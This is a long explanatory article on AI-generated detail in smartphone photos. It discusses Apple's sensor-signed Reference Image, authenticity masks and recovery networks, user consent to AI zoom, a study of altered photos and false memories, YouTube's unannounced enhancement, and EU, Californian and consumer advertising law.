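People who want less processing can use a different camera app. Lux's Halide, for example, has had a mode called Process Zero since 2024, which makes a photo from a single RAW frame without AI. Apple's *Photo capture* documentation shows developers how to request minimally processed images.

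A single frame has nearly three times as much noise as a merged eight-frame burst. Since the iPhone 15, the default iPhone photo has instead been a 24-megapixel picture that combines a merged 12-megapixel image with a 48-megapixel frame for fine detail.

Apps that need a finished photo can still request lighter processing by prioritizing speed over quality. If an app turns on a setting for fast shooting, the phone also switches to lighter processing automatically when someone takes several photos in quick succession. Two photos taken seconds apart may therefore have been processed differently, which matters to an examiner trying to reproduce one of them.

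All these apps depend on the phone's operating system to pass on the sensor's data. If an attacker has taken control of the operating system, the app may receive a fake picture and save it as RAW.

### How Apple Reference Image works

Apple Reference Image is meant to prevent that attack. Apple (2026) announced it on 9 September for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. A user who turns on Reference mode gets an ordinary photo and can later request a reference image to compare with it. The Photos app shows the two together, and other apps can display them too.

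The process starts at the factory, where each sensor generates its own private key and never releases it, according to Gregory (2026) in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* Apple certifies only the matching public key. Sam Gregory has worked on trusted camera apps at the human rights group WITNESS and on the C2PA standard, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

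When the user turns on Reference mode, the sensor restarts. Apple (2026) explains in its design paper of 15 September that the sensor then signs the pixel data immediately after capture, and that the sensor's own firmware can't modify the data. This protects against an attacker who feeds false pixels into the connection between the sensor and the rest of the phone, or who breaks into the operating system and alters the picture before it is signed.

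Some information, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom, comes from outside the sensor. The phone's security chip, the Secure Enclave, signs these values separately, and the values can't alter the pixels.

The phone also needs to show when it took the photo, without relying on a clock that the user or an attacker could change. It requests a signed time stamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. After taking a photo, it requests another. Suppose the first stamp is from 14:05 and the second from 14:13. The sensor signs the first stamp along with the pixels, so the signature can't be older than 14:05. The second stamp shows that the signed data already existed at 14:13, so the photo must date from the eight minutes in between.

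TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) explains that an offline phone can add the later stamp when it reconnects. The delay widens the range of times when the photo could have been taken. After a weekend in the mountains without a signal, the two stamps might show only that the user took the photo at some point that weekend.

The signed pixels, metadata and time stamps form what Apple calls a secure digital negative, which is stored on the phone. To turn it into a picture, the user sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple servers designed so that nobody, including Apple's staff, can see the data they process. TechSpot reports that the servers check both signatures and confirm that the sensor and security chip belong to the same iPhone and that the software handling the image is an approved version. They then do only the processing needed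 to make the picture viewable, such as demosaicing, tone mapping and compression, and sign the resulting JPEG.

Developing the picture on Apple's servers protects it from a hacked phone. It also protects the photographer's privacy, because every reference image carries the same Apple signature and an outsider can't tell whether two of them came from the same phone. The signature combines RSA-3072, an established method, with ML-DSA-87, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

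Apple has also planned for someone defeating these protections. An AI model on its servers scores each picture on whether its data looks like the output of a real Apple sensor. Apple can then revoke one image or every image from a suspect sensor, without looking at the pictures. Apple keeps how the model works secret, which Gregory considers defensible because publishing it would help forgers. The secrecy also prevents a court from checking how the model scores pictures.

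Demosaicing estimates most of a reference image's colour values, so the image still isn't a pure measurement. But the processing Gregory describes has no generative step, so the image should not contain the kind of detail that AI zoom invents.

Once the user develops the negative, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the user restores it. The negative is worth restoring for anyone who expects to need the photo as evidence, because it holds the sensor data from before even the minimal processing.

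### Is Apple right about C2PA?

Apple's paper criticises systems based on C2PA, the standard the Pixel uses for signed records. It objects that they attach the record after capture, that a failure anywhere in the chain of edits can undermine the record without the viewer noticing, and that the record can tie a picture to a particular device or person.

The strongest objection is that the Pixel 10 signs a finished JPEG, so its signature protects any changes the camera's software has already made, including any invented detail. Apple's sensor signs the data before that software can change it.

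The privacy objection applies much more to Leica's M11-P, whose record includes the camera's serial number, than to the Pixel, which uses a new certificate for every photo. Apple also says earlier systems took the time from the device's general operating system. That can produce a wrong date, as it did in the Leica record, but the Pixel keeps a separate secure clock.

Content Credentials can list the edits someone made, down to the exact exposure setting. With only a reference image, the viewer has to find the edits by comparing the two pictures. This works well if someone has removed a person from a crowd, but a small change to an eye or a digit would be easy to miss. Apple plans to support SynthID, a watermark for AI-generated and AI-edited images, later in 2026, and describes the features as complementary.

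### Objections to Apple's design

A valid reference image can show a fake scene. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers pointed out that a user could photograph a screen. The sensor would correctly sign what it recorded, even if that was an AI-generated picture on a monitor. If the Reddit user who photographed a blurred moon on a monitor had used Reference mode, the signed image would have accurately recorded the doctored picture.

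Software can look for signs of a photographed screen, and Gregory writes that specialist camera apps have done so for some time. Apple's paper doesn't specify whether its fraud model does the same.

Others dislike the dependence on Apple's servers. Tsai (2026), in *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max*, could not see why the feature needed them. Apple answers that a phone under an attacker's control can't be trusted to develop its own evidence. That is a good reason to use a separate machine, but not necessarily one run by the company that made the phone. If Apple closed the service, owners of undeveloped negatives could not turn them into signed reference images. The promised anonymity also depends on the servers working as Apple describes.

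The opt-in design limits the feature's use more than either objection does. A reference image exists only if the photographer turned on the mode beforehand, and a bystander filming an unexpected arrest is unlikely to have done so. Most genuine iPhone photos will have no reference image, so the lack of one isn't a reason to doubt a photo.

The mode also works only with the main camera, so it is weakest for distant subjects, where cameras are most likely to invent detail. The iPhone 18 Pro's telephoto camera takes 12-megapixel photos at 8× zoom, each about 4,000 pixels wide. The main camera's 48-megapixel image is about 8,000 pixels wide, but only about 1,000 of those cover the view at 8×. A reference image of the distant car would therefore record the plate with at most a quarter as many pixels across as an ordinary zoomed photo.

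Finally, many people can't use Reference Image yet. Apple said in its announcement that it would not be available in China at launch because of regulatory requirements. In the European Union, iPhone 18 Pro owners could not take reference images at launch, though people with Apple's latest software could develop and view them. Apple gave no reason for the EU restriction.

### Marking the doubtful pixels

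Punnappurath and colleagues at Samsung's AI centre in Toronto have proposed that cameras save an authenticity mask with each photo, without the user having to choose a special mode. The mask marks every pixel as either authentic or possibly invented. A viewer could lay it over the picture and see, for example, that the 6 on the licence plate was doubtful.

The phone makes the mask while processing the photo, when it still has the versions from before and after each learned step. How it makes the mask depends on how much control the manufacturer has over the network.

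Sometimes the manufacturer has bought a finished network and can't change it. The phone then looks for a smooth formula, $g$, that turns the colours of the input picture, $u$, into those of the output, $v$, as closely as possible. It marks the pixel at position $p$ if the output still differs from the formula's prediction by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$M_p = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |v_p - g(u_p)| > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

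A formula of this kind gives the same output colour to every pixel that started with the same colour. It can brighten a picture or make it warmer, but it can't add a cloud to a plain white sky. In one test, a network for correcting exposure added cloud-like shapes to a sky so bright that the sensor had recorded no detail in it. The formula predicted a plain sky, and the mask marked the clouds.

One weakness is that legitimate processing can also depend on neighbouring pixels. Ordinary sharpening, for example, changes two pixels of the same colour differently if one is near an edge, so the phone might mark them as invented. The researchers suggest using different formulas for different processing steps, but a more flexible formula could also reproduce the invented detail.

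If the manufacturer trains its own network, the phone can separate the two kinds of content more directly. Engineers first train the network with a reconstruction loss, save a copy, and then continue training with a perceptual or adversarial loss. The phone runs both versions on each photo and marks the pixels where their outputs differ by more than a threshold.

Punnappurath and colleagues tried this with Real-ESRGAN, the model that turned a brown eye green. After training for realism, the Korean character 호 looked more like 오 or 모, and the digits 9 and 6 looked like 0. The mask marked all of these changes. In a variation, engineers freeze the first network and train a second one to add the realistic detail, so the second network's output is a map of what it added. On a Chinese licence plate, this version marked a 皖 that now looked like 铃.

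The phone has to keep the mask through every step of processing the photo. For the building described earlier, the phone marks the pixels around the windows after the demosaicing block, then adds parts of the sky and walls to the mask after the enhancement block. The other two blocks pass the mask on unchanged. If the phone saves one bit per pixel for each of the four blocks instead of a single combined bit, an examiner can also see which block was responsible for each marked pixel, but the file is larger.

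A combined mask takes up little space. For a 12-megapixel photo of two to four megabytes, a full-size mask needs about 150 to 300 kilobytes after compression. Halving its width and height reduces this to between 64 and 96 kilobytes, which adds 2 to 3% to the file.

The mask would probably be less precise than in the illustration of the car, where it marks only the wrong digit. The phone can identify which pixels the generative step changed, but not which digits are wrong, and turning a blurry 5 into a sharp 5 also changes pixels. On a real plate, the mask might mark every character. That would be a fair warning, but readers couldn't tell from it which character to question.

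The method could also miss invented detail. It treats the output of a network trained for reconstruction as authentic, but the tests on telescope images showed that such a network can invent textures too. If both versions of a network invent the same texture, the mask won't mark it because their outputs don't differ there. The paper demonstrates its masks on individual pictures and doesn't measure how often they miss invented detail or mark real detail by mistake.

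### Undoing the enhancement

A mask can warn people about the 6 but can't show them what was there before, so Masud and colleagues designed a method to recover the earlier picture. Three of them worked at Samsung and had also written the paper on masks.

When the phone takes a photo, it briefly has both $u$, the picture before the generative step, and $v$, the picture after it. Saving both would take up a lot of space. Instead, the phone trains a tiny network to work out the difference between them, saves that network inside the photo file, and discards $u$. Later, anyone with the file can run the network and subtract its output:

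$$\hat{u}_p = v_p - \Theta(p,\ w_p)$$

Here $\hat{u}_p$ is the recovered colour at position $p$, and $w_p$ is a list of 64 numbers that an encoder produces to describe the finished photo around that point. The developers train a separate encoder in advance for each kind of enhancement. $\Theta$ is the decoder, which the phone adjusts to each photo by testing it on random pixels and correcting its errors 1,000 times. The encoder and decoder together take up 180 kilobytes, including 53 for the decoder.

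The training uses only a reconstruction loss, to avoid replacing one set of inventions with another. The test measures accuracy as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared error for pixel values from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR is better, and every extra 6 decibels halves the typical error. The table compares the method with a much larger, 64-megabyte network that estimates the earlier picture from the finished photo alone.

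| Type of picture | Test images | With stored data | Typical error (0–255 scale) | Without stored data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged photos | 50 | 32.96 dB | 5.7 | 32.25 dB |
| Enlarged text | 200 | 31.26 dB | 7.0 | 27.22 dB |
| Brightened dark photos | 50 | 36.34 dB | 3.9 | 23.04 dB |

The stored data helps most with dark photos, because the large network can't infer from a brightened picture how dark the original was. The typical error for these photos is small, but pixel values in a very dark picture are low, so an error of four levels can be a large share of the signal. The error also grows when someone brightens the picture to inspect it.

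For enlarged photos, the stored data improves the average score by only 0.7 decibels. But an average over a whole picture is a poor measure of the details that matter most. If a digit covered 800 pixels of a 12-megapixel photo and the method got every one of them wrong by 100 levels, a score of about 35 decibels would fall by only 0.14. The examples are more encouraging, with the method restoring an "i" that had become an "l", a missing bag strap and a QR code that had stopped working.

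A simpler alternative is to save the difference between the two pictures as a heavily compressed JPEG. Masud and colleagues compared this with their method on enlarged photos of about 12 megapixels.

| What the phone stores | Size | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 180 KB | 35.12 dB |
| JPEG difference, strongest compression | 181 KB | 27.44 dB |
| JPEG difference, medium compression | 277 KB | 32.45 dB |
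| JPEG difference, lightest compression | 416 KB | 34.67 dB |

At the same size, the network's typical error is less than half the JPEG's. Unlike the JPEG, the network also stays the same size for larger photos. But the comparison stops at 416 kilobytes, and a phone could save a second photo of two to four megabytes. For evidence, the second photo seems the better choice because, although it takes more storage, it avoids the errors of a network that estimates part of the picture.

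Adjusting the network is also slow. It took about three seconds on a V100, a powerful graphics processor for desktop computers and servers, and the researchers did not test it on a phone. They also used public image collections instead of pictures from a phone camera.

The "authentic" image depended on the type of photo. For dark photos, it was the original dark image. For text, it was an artificially generated low-resolution image, enlarged by interpolation. For ordinary photos, it was the output of Real-ESRGAN after its reconstruction training, so the method recovered one model's estimate from another's. If Real-ESRGAN had invented detail, a perfect recovery would restore the invented detail.

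Samsung's involvement in both papers gives the researchers first-hand knowledge of how phone cameras work. It also means employees of a company accused of inventing detail in moon photos helped decide what should count as authentic. Neither paper describes a phone on sale that uses its method.

### What each design proves, costs and leaves out

Only Apple's design ties a picture to a real sensor. The mask and the recovery network can help people understand an untampered file, but someone could replace either with a false version. Both papers mention encryption or hiding the data inside the image as possible protection, but test neither. A signature like the one in Content Credentials could also protect the mask and the network.

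| Design | What it can show | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame RAW file | Nearly what the sensor recorded | More noise and a larger file | Proof of where the file came from |
| Apple Reference Image | That an iPhone sensor recorded this light between two known times | Turning on the mode beforehand and using Apple's servers | Other lenses, ordinary photos, and whether the scene was a screen |
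| Authenticity mask | Where a learned step may have invented detail | About 64 to 300 KB, plus extra processing | The earlier picture, and inventions the comparison misses |
| Recovery network | Roughly how the picture looked before enhancement | 180 KB and several seconds of computing | Exact pixels, and inventions from earlier steps |
| Second copy, as on the Pixel | The picture before the generative zoom | Space for another photo | Changes made by the rest of the camera's processing |

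A manufacturer could combine these designs. In the car example, a mask could show everyone who opened the photo that the plate number was doubtful, while a signed copy from before the zoom would let an examiner check which other plates fit the blur. The phone could create both automatically, so the photographer wouldn't need to know in advance that the picture would matter.

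## Do users know about generated detail and agree to it?

Most phone owners have probably never meaningfully agreed to generated detail, because phones rarely ask. Makers tend to explain it on a help page or in a label that appears after the shot. The people in the picture and those who see it later usually have no say.

### What agreement would involve

The agreement of the photographer with the distant car would mean little unless the phone told her beforehand that it might make up part of the picture. A label on the finished photo would come too late, because the car would be gone by the time she read it. She would also need a way to refuse the made-up detail without losing something unrelated, such as correct exposure.

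People often discover only later that a photo matters, so they should be able to get back a version without the added detail. If a user has never opened the settings, the phone should do what most people expect of a camera.

### Notice, choice, undo and defaults on four makes of phone

Google comes closest to meeting these conditions, at least for its AI zoom. In *Take high-quality photos on your Pixel phone or tablet*, it tells Pixel 10 Pro owners about the second copy saved without generative AI, and the Pixel 11 Pro still provides one, according to droid.tools. The zoom relies on a downloadable model that owners can uninstall from the camera settings.

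Some phones come with the model already installed, though, so an owner could use it without seeing the download page. The on-screen tag that Johnson saw in Google's demonstration appeared only on the finished picture, so it didn't notify the user before capture. An owner can refuse generated detail by uninstalling the model, but the phone then can't zoom past 30×. An owner who wants a plain 100× photo has to let the phone make the generated one as well.

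Samsung tells people who want a photo "without AI support" to turn off Scene Optimizer, the setting that controls its moon processing. But that also turns off the automatic darkening of the moon, so users who don't want the extra craters must set the exposure by hand to keep the moon from looking too bright.

The description of the switch is a bigger problem. Samsung's *Use camera features on Galaxy S26* says that Scene Optimizer adjusts "exposure, contrast, white balance, and more". If the S26 treats the moon as earlier models did, the added detail must come under "and more". TechRadar's *Samsung denies that its S23 Ultra Space Zoom moon photos are fake* said that the feature "goes way beyond adjusting exposure". It also quoted Samsung as saying that the switch controls "automatic detail enhancements", a description that would have been much more informative for S26 owners.

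There is little evidence about Samsung's defaults. In *Scene Optimisation Set As Default*, a post on Samsung's forum, ItzZia (2022) complained that the feature was on after the camera settings were reset. Another owner, K3n0b1 (2024), complained in *"Intelligent" Optimisation* that a separate setting, Intelligent Optimisation, offered only maximum, medium and minimum, and asked, "How about not on at all?" A guide from the fan site Sammy Fans (2021), since updated for newer software, explains that the minimum setting skips optimisation after the picture is taken. Any processing during capture may still happen.

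Xiaomi owners can turn off Supermoon mode, as Notebookcheck points out. But that helps only if they know the mode exists and notice that it has turned on automatically, which they could easily miss during an eclipse. None of the reports on the failed eclipse photos mentions an unaltered copy for people who noticed too late.

Apple's generative tools, which work on photos after capture, may offer a clearer way to inform users and get their agreement. In June 2026 Apple showed a tool called Extend, which invents scenery beyond the edges of a photo. The owner has to start the edit, so there is little risk that they won't know about it, and the Photos app keeps the original. According to *Apple’s Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, Extend can enlarge a picture only once, by 25%, and Apple's tools won't alter the main subject's face.

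Owners have less control over what an iPhone does while taking a picture. Those who want less processing have to choose a RAW format, another camera app or, on the iPhone 18 Pro, the opt-in Reference mode.

| Feature | Notice before capture | Real choice | Undo | Expected default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Pro Zoom | On a help page and in the model download menu | Partial, since refusing also limits zoom to 30× | Yes, from the second copy | Disputed |
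| Samsung's moon processing | On a help page, but not in the S26 description of the setting | Partial, since the switch also affects exposure | No second copy described | Doubtful, and apparently on by default |
| Xiaomi's Supermoon | The mode can start by itself | Yes, if the owner notices | No second copy reported | No, at least for an eclipse |
| Apple's Extend | The owner starts the edit | Yes | Yes, from the original | Yes |

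### Is every phone photo processed anyway?

Makers might object that these conditions unfairly single out one kind of processing. Isaac Reynolds, who manages the Pixel camera, told Johnson that Google had tuned its AI zoom "very carefully to just be a picture", and that it didn't change what people expect from a camera. On this view, users don't need to agree to it separately.

PetaPixel's *Samsung Argues That There is ‘No Such Thing as a Real Picture’* (2024) quotes Patrick Chomet, Samsung's head of customer experience, as concluding that "there is no real picture, full stop" after asking whether a photo is real if AI has helped with the zoom, the autofocus and the scene.

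Yet Chomet also said that questions of authenticity were very important. He distinguished customers who want to make something new from those who want a picture "as accurate and complete as possible". He said Samsung uses AI to erase shadows and reflections for the second group. But shadows and reflections were part of the scene, and someone who wanted an accurate record might not expect the phone to remove them.

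His examples also mix different uses of AI. Autofocus may use AI to move the lens before the light reaches the sensor, which affects what the camera records. Zoom software may use AI to add something the camera never recorded, such as a false digit on a licence plate.

A more useful test for separating estimates from inventions is whether the photo would have changed if the scene had been different. Ordinary sharpening passes as long as the two scenes produce different sensor readings. The craters that Xiaomi's phones put on the sun fail badly.

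The boundary is gradual, though, and the makers are right about that. Even basic noise reduction can draw on expectations. Suppose the software has learned to expect a brightness of $m$ at some spot, and the sensor gives a noisy reading $y$. If both the scene and the noise vary along bell curves, the most accurate estimate is

$$\hat{x} = w\,y + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

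Here $\sigma_x^2$ measures how much real scenes vary around $m$, and $\sigma_n^2$ measures how much the noise varies. In good light, $\sigma_x^2$ might be 99 times as large as $\sigma_n^2$. Then $w$ is 0.99, and the result depends almost entirely on the reading. If $\sigma_n^2$ is 99 times as large as $\sigma_x^2$ instead, $w$ is 0.01, and the result would be nearly the same whatever was in the scene.

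There is no clear point between those extremes where estimating becomes inventing. But phone makers could choose a point at which to start telling users about generated detail, and Google already switches methods at 30× zoom.

AppleInsider, a site devoted to Apple's products, argues that the Pixel's zoom moves "from enhancement into invention", whereas Apple's software works only with data the camera captured and creates no new pixels. The distinction is broadly sound, but "new pixels" is a poor way to express it, because demosaicing also creates new colour values, and a network that works only on captured data can still invent texture.

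Apple's camera software chief, Jon McCormack, defined a photograph in 2024 as a celebration of something that "really, actually happened", as quoted in MacStories' *Apple’s Definition of a “Photo”*. MacStories called this definition a great baseline and Samsung's position nihilistic. The blog post *What Is a Photo?* found nothing profound in Apple's definition.

The definition rules out a picture of a party that never took place. It is much less helpful for the distant car, because the car and its plate were real, and a photo of something real can still get an important detail wrong.

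### The case for a pleasing memory

Many people would rather have a sharp, well-lit picture of their child's birthday than a forensic record of it. The dark, grainy frame from a small sensor also differs from what the parents saw, so some processing may bring the photo closer to their experience.

During the 2023 argument over Samsung, Johnson wrote in *Samsung’s Moon photos are fake* that the moon processing was a small step from what phones already did. Phones brighten faces and make food more colourful, and their owners are generally happy with the results. She thought people would riot if Apple stopped flattering faces. One of her examples was Google's Face Unblur, which works in the background without anyone turning it on and makes it much easier to photograph two toddlers at once.

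That is a good argument against asking users' permission for every processing step, such as demosaicing. People can reasonably accept a camera's usual behaviour without knowing how it works, just as they accept a car's automatic gearbox.

Johnson wrote that it would be weird if a phone added sprigs of parsley to a photo of dinner. She thought the moon was different because everyone on Earth sees the same one, so the phone was making an educated guess about what should be there. She added that, apart from the moon, Samsung's zoom worked only with the data it had and wouldn't add windows to a building. This defence is weaker now that phones have general AI zoom. When Johnson tested the Pixel two years later, it turned lamps into windows.

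Google has described the Pixel as capturing "memories" instead of photos. If the owner wants a memory, a phone can provide an improved picture and still keep an untouched copy. The two aims conflict mainly when the phone keeps only the improved version, because an altered picture can affect what its owner remembers.

### Can an altered photo change what people remember?

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested this with 200 people in the United States. Participants spent two minutes looking through 24 ordinary pictures, including holiday views, news photos and a wedding, then played Pac-Man for two minutes.

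The researchers then divided the participants into four groups of about 50. The first group saw the same pictures again. The second saw the set after the researchers had changed 12 of the 24 pictures with Photoshop's AI tools. The third saw five-second AI-generated videos made from the original pictures, and the fourth saw videos made from the edited ones.

Some edits changed people, for example by giving a woman a different expression. Others added a military vehicle or removed signs of melting ice. Finally, everyone saw each picture with the important part masked and answered a question about the *original*, such as whether the bride had been smiling. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory. The table gives the averages for the 12 pictures that had edited versions.

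| What people saw the second time | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The original pictures | 2.27 | 7.94 |
| AI videos of the originals | 2.84 | 6.98 |
| AI-edited pictures | 3.77 | 6.47 |
| AI videos of the edited pictures | 4.64 | 5.26 |

People who saw edited pictures made about 1.5 more mistakes than the control group, an increase of two-thirds. Videos of edited pictures roughly doubled the control group's number. Videos of unedited pictures also raised it, but not by enough to rule out chance. People were also about 10% more confident in their false memories after seeing edited pictures, and about 19% more confident after seeing videos of edited pictures.

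Edits to people produced the most errors. When those edits appeared in videos, 45.3% of answers were wrong. Neither familiarity with AI filters nor scepticism about official information made a significant difference.

Every group in the experiment saw the label "AI-enhanced image" on the second set, and the instructions had said that these pictures would be filtered versions. People still mixed up what they had seen in the two sets, so a general warning doesn't reliably protect memory. The experiment can't show whether the label helped a little, because no group saw the pictures without it.

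Looking at your own phone photos differs from this set-up, in which participants saw scenes from other people's lives for about five seconds each. Someone who was at a wedding has much more to remember it by. On the other hand, the test took place within minutes, while people look at their own photos for years as their memory of the original experience fades.

Most AI zoom also makes smaller changes than the researchers did. Invented texture in a distant hedge, for example, is unlikely to give anyone a false memory. Group-photo composites are closer to the changes in the study because they can alter who was smiling. Pataranutaporn and colleagues mention Google's Best Take as an example of AI that alters pictures as people take them.

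### What surveys have asked

No published survey seems to cover whether phone owners know their camera can invent detail, or whether they would choose this if given the option. The available polls are about related questions.

Android Authority's *New survey suggests Google has work to do* (2025) reports almost 2,000 votes from readers on early samples of the Pixel 10 Pro's zoom. Of these, 15.3% said it seemed good, 42.4% called it okay but in need of improvement, and 42.2% found it a big disappointment. The voters were readers of a phone website who chose to take part. They were judging quality and might have approved of a better-looking picture, so the votes don't show whether they wanted generated detail.

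A more representative survey, by the Pew Research Center in June 2025, asked roughly 5,000 American adults about AI-made content in general. Of these, 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text were made by people or AI, and 53% had little or no confidence that they could. The question didn't mention cameras, and some respondents might not count a zoomed photo as AI-made. Still, the answers make it hard to assume that people don't care whether their phones generate detail in photos.

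A useful survey would show people the same photo with and without generated detail, explain the difference, and ask which version the phone should save by default. It would also have to use photos of different subjects, because someone might accept invented leaves but object to an invented face.

### The person in the picture and the person who sees it

Even a perfect settings menu gives a choice only to the phone's owner. A woman in the background of a street photo can't see which features are on, and she may not know she was photographed.

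Google keeps its AI zoom away from people, which gives the person being photographed some protection, provided the phone detects them. droid.tools reports that Google still recommends the zoom for inanimate objects. Other features alter faces deliberately. The phone's owner can retouch a friend's skin or, with Best Take, choose the friend's expression from another frame. The friend might be delighted with the result or might have preferred to look as tired as they really did.

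Default settings therefore matter more to the person photographed than to the photographer, who can change them. This is a good reason to leave face changes off until someone asks for them. On the Pixel, face retouching can be set to off, "subtle" or "smooth". For composites, it is fairest for the owner to show friends the result before sharing it.

People who see the photo later have even less information than the photographer, because they often receive it without its label or the second copy. They also can't undo the changes or set the camera to take a plainer picture. If the photo of the car reaches an insurance company, the employee who reads the plate hasn't agreed to generated detail, even if the photographer understood every setting.

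### YouTube's unannounced enhancement

A dispute in 2025 shows how people react when a company makes this choice for them. That summer, some YouTube creators noticed that skin seemed smoother and edges sharper in their Shorts, the site's brief vertical videos, than in the files they had uploaded. The musicians Rick Beato and Rhett Shull were among those who spoke out. Shull worried mainly that viewers would think he had used AI, which would misrepresent him and his work.

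In August, YouTube confirmed that it was experimenting on selected Shorts to reduce blur and noise and improve clarity. Its creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, said the process used "traditional machine learning", not generative AI, and compared it to what a modern smartphone does when recording video. After complaints, he said YouTube was working on an opt-out.

YouTube's processing may well have been similar to a phone's, but someone who buys a phone at least chooses the camera, sees the result on its screen and can take another picture. YouTube altered the creators' finished videos without giving them notice or a choice. The creators still had their own files, but their viewers saw only the altered version.

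Saying that the software wasn't generative didn't settle the matter either. The creators objected to how they looked and to not having been asked, and both objections apply whatever kind of network was used.

### European labelling law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output as artificially generated or manipulated, in a form that software can read. A phone maker could comply without asking photographers whether they agree to generated detail.

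The article has an exception for systems that perform an "assistive function for standard editing", or that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Brightening a dark room should fall within it. AI zoom is harder to classify because sharpening the edges of a brick wall doesn't change a photo's meaning, but turning DEF-8765 into DEF-6765 does. The same model could therefore fall inside the exception for one picture and outside it for the next, and the phone can't detect the difference. The safe course for a maker is to mark every picture the model processes, as Google does.

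Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but under a deal EU negotiators reached in May, generative systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December to add the marks. The Pixel 10 Pro's zoom would probably have qualified for the extra time, but the Pixel 11 Pro probably would not, because Google announced it on 12 August.

The Act separately requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity. Its definition of deepfakes includes altered pictures of real objects and places that would falsely appear authentic. A newspaper that published a misleading AI-zoomed photo might therefore have to disclose the use of AI, while someone who sent the same picture to a family group would not.

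### California's rules for cameras

California's AI Transparency Act goes further in one respect by naming the devices that take pictures. Lawmakers passed it in 2024 and amended it in 2025. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in the images those systems create. It is debatable whether a model inside a camera app counts as such a system.

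From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must let users see standard provenance data attached to a file and must not knowingly remove it. Platforms have often removed this data, so these rules should help later viewers more than any phone setting.

Makers of phones and other capture devices will have to offer owners the option of a hidden disclosure in each photo and include it by default, as far as this is technically feasible under established standards. The disclosure must name the manufacturer and the device, and give the time and date when the device created or altered the content. These duties apply to models first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028.

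That list doesn't include whether a model added detail, so a phone could attach a compliant record to the photo of the car and the viewer still wouldn't know that the 6 is false.

### Misleading advertising

Consumer law may also cover generated detail through the claims used to sell phones. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids presenting a product in a way that deceives the average consumer about its main characteristics, even if each statement is true.

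The older kind of misleading phone camera advertisement showed images from a different camera. In 2012, Nokia apologised for a video that seemed to show steady footage from its Lumia 920, after viewers spotted a professional camera crew reflected in a window. With AI zoom, the advertised picture can come from the phone itself and still give a false idea of what the lens can capture.

In 1965, the US Supreme Court ruled on a Colgate-Palmolive commercial that appeared to show shaving cream softening sandpaper so well that a razor shaved it clean. The "sandpaper" was loose sand on a sheet of plexiglass. The Court agreed with the FTC that the hidden substitution was deceptive even if the cream could do what the commercial claimed, because viewers believed they were seeing the proof for themselves. An advertisement that presented a 100× photo as proof of a lens's sharpness might face the same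 objection.

What users know about generated detail depends largely on how phone makers describe it. Google tells shoppers that generative AI rebuilds the distant image with "new, detail-rich pixels", so a buyer who reads that sentence has been told. But Google also introduces its sample photos by saying that a distant egret appears "with stunning detail", and explains only further down that AI supplies what the sensor couldn't capture. On its S26 page, Samsung invites people to zoom in and "capture stunning details", which suggests that the camera records those details rather than generating them. Whether that is misleading depends on how much the phone adds, which the page doesn't explain.

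No court appears to have decided a consumer's claim over detail that a phone added, such as the one Peng Lin planned to bring against Huawei. Even a successful case would mainly help the phone's buyers, since the law on misleading advertising protects customers, not the strangers in their photos.
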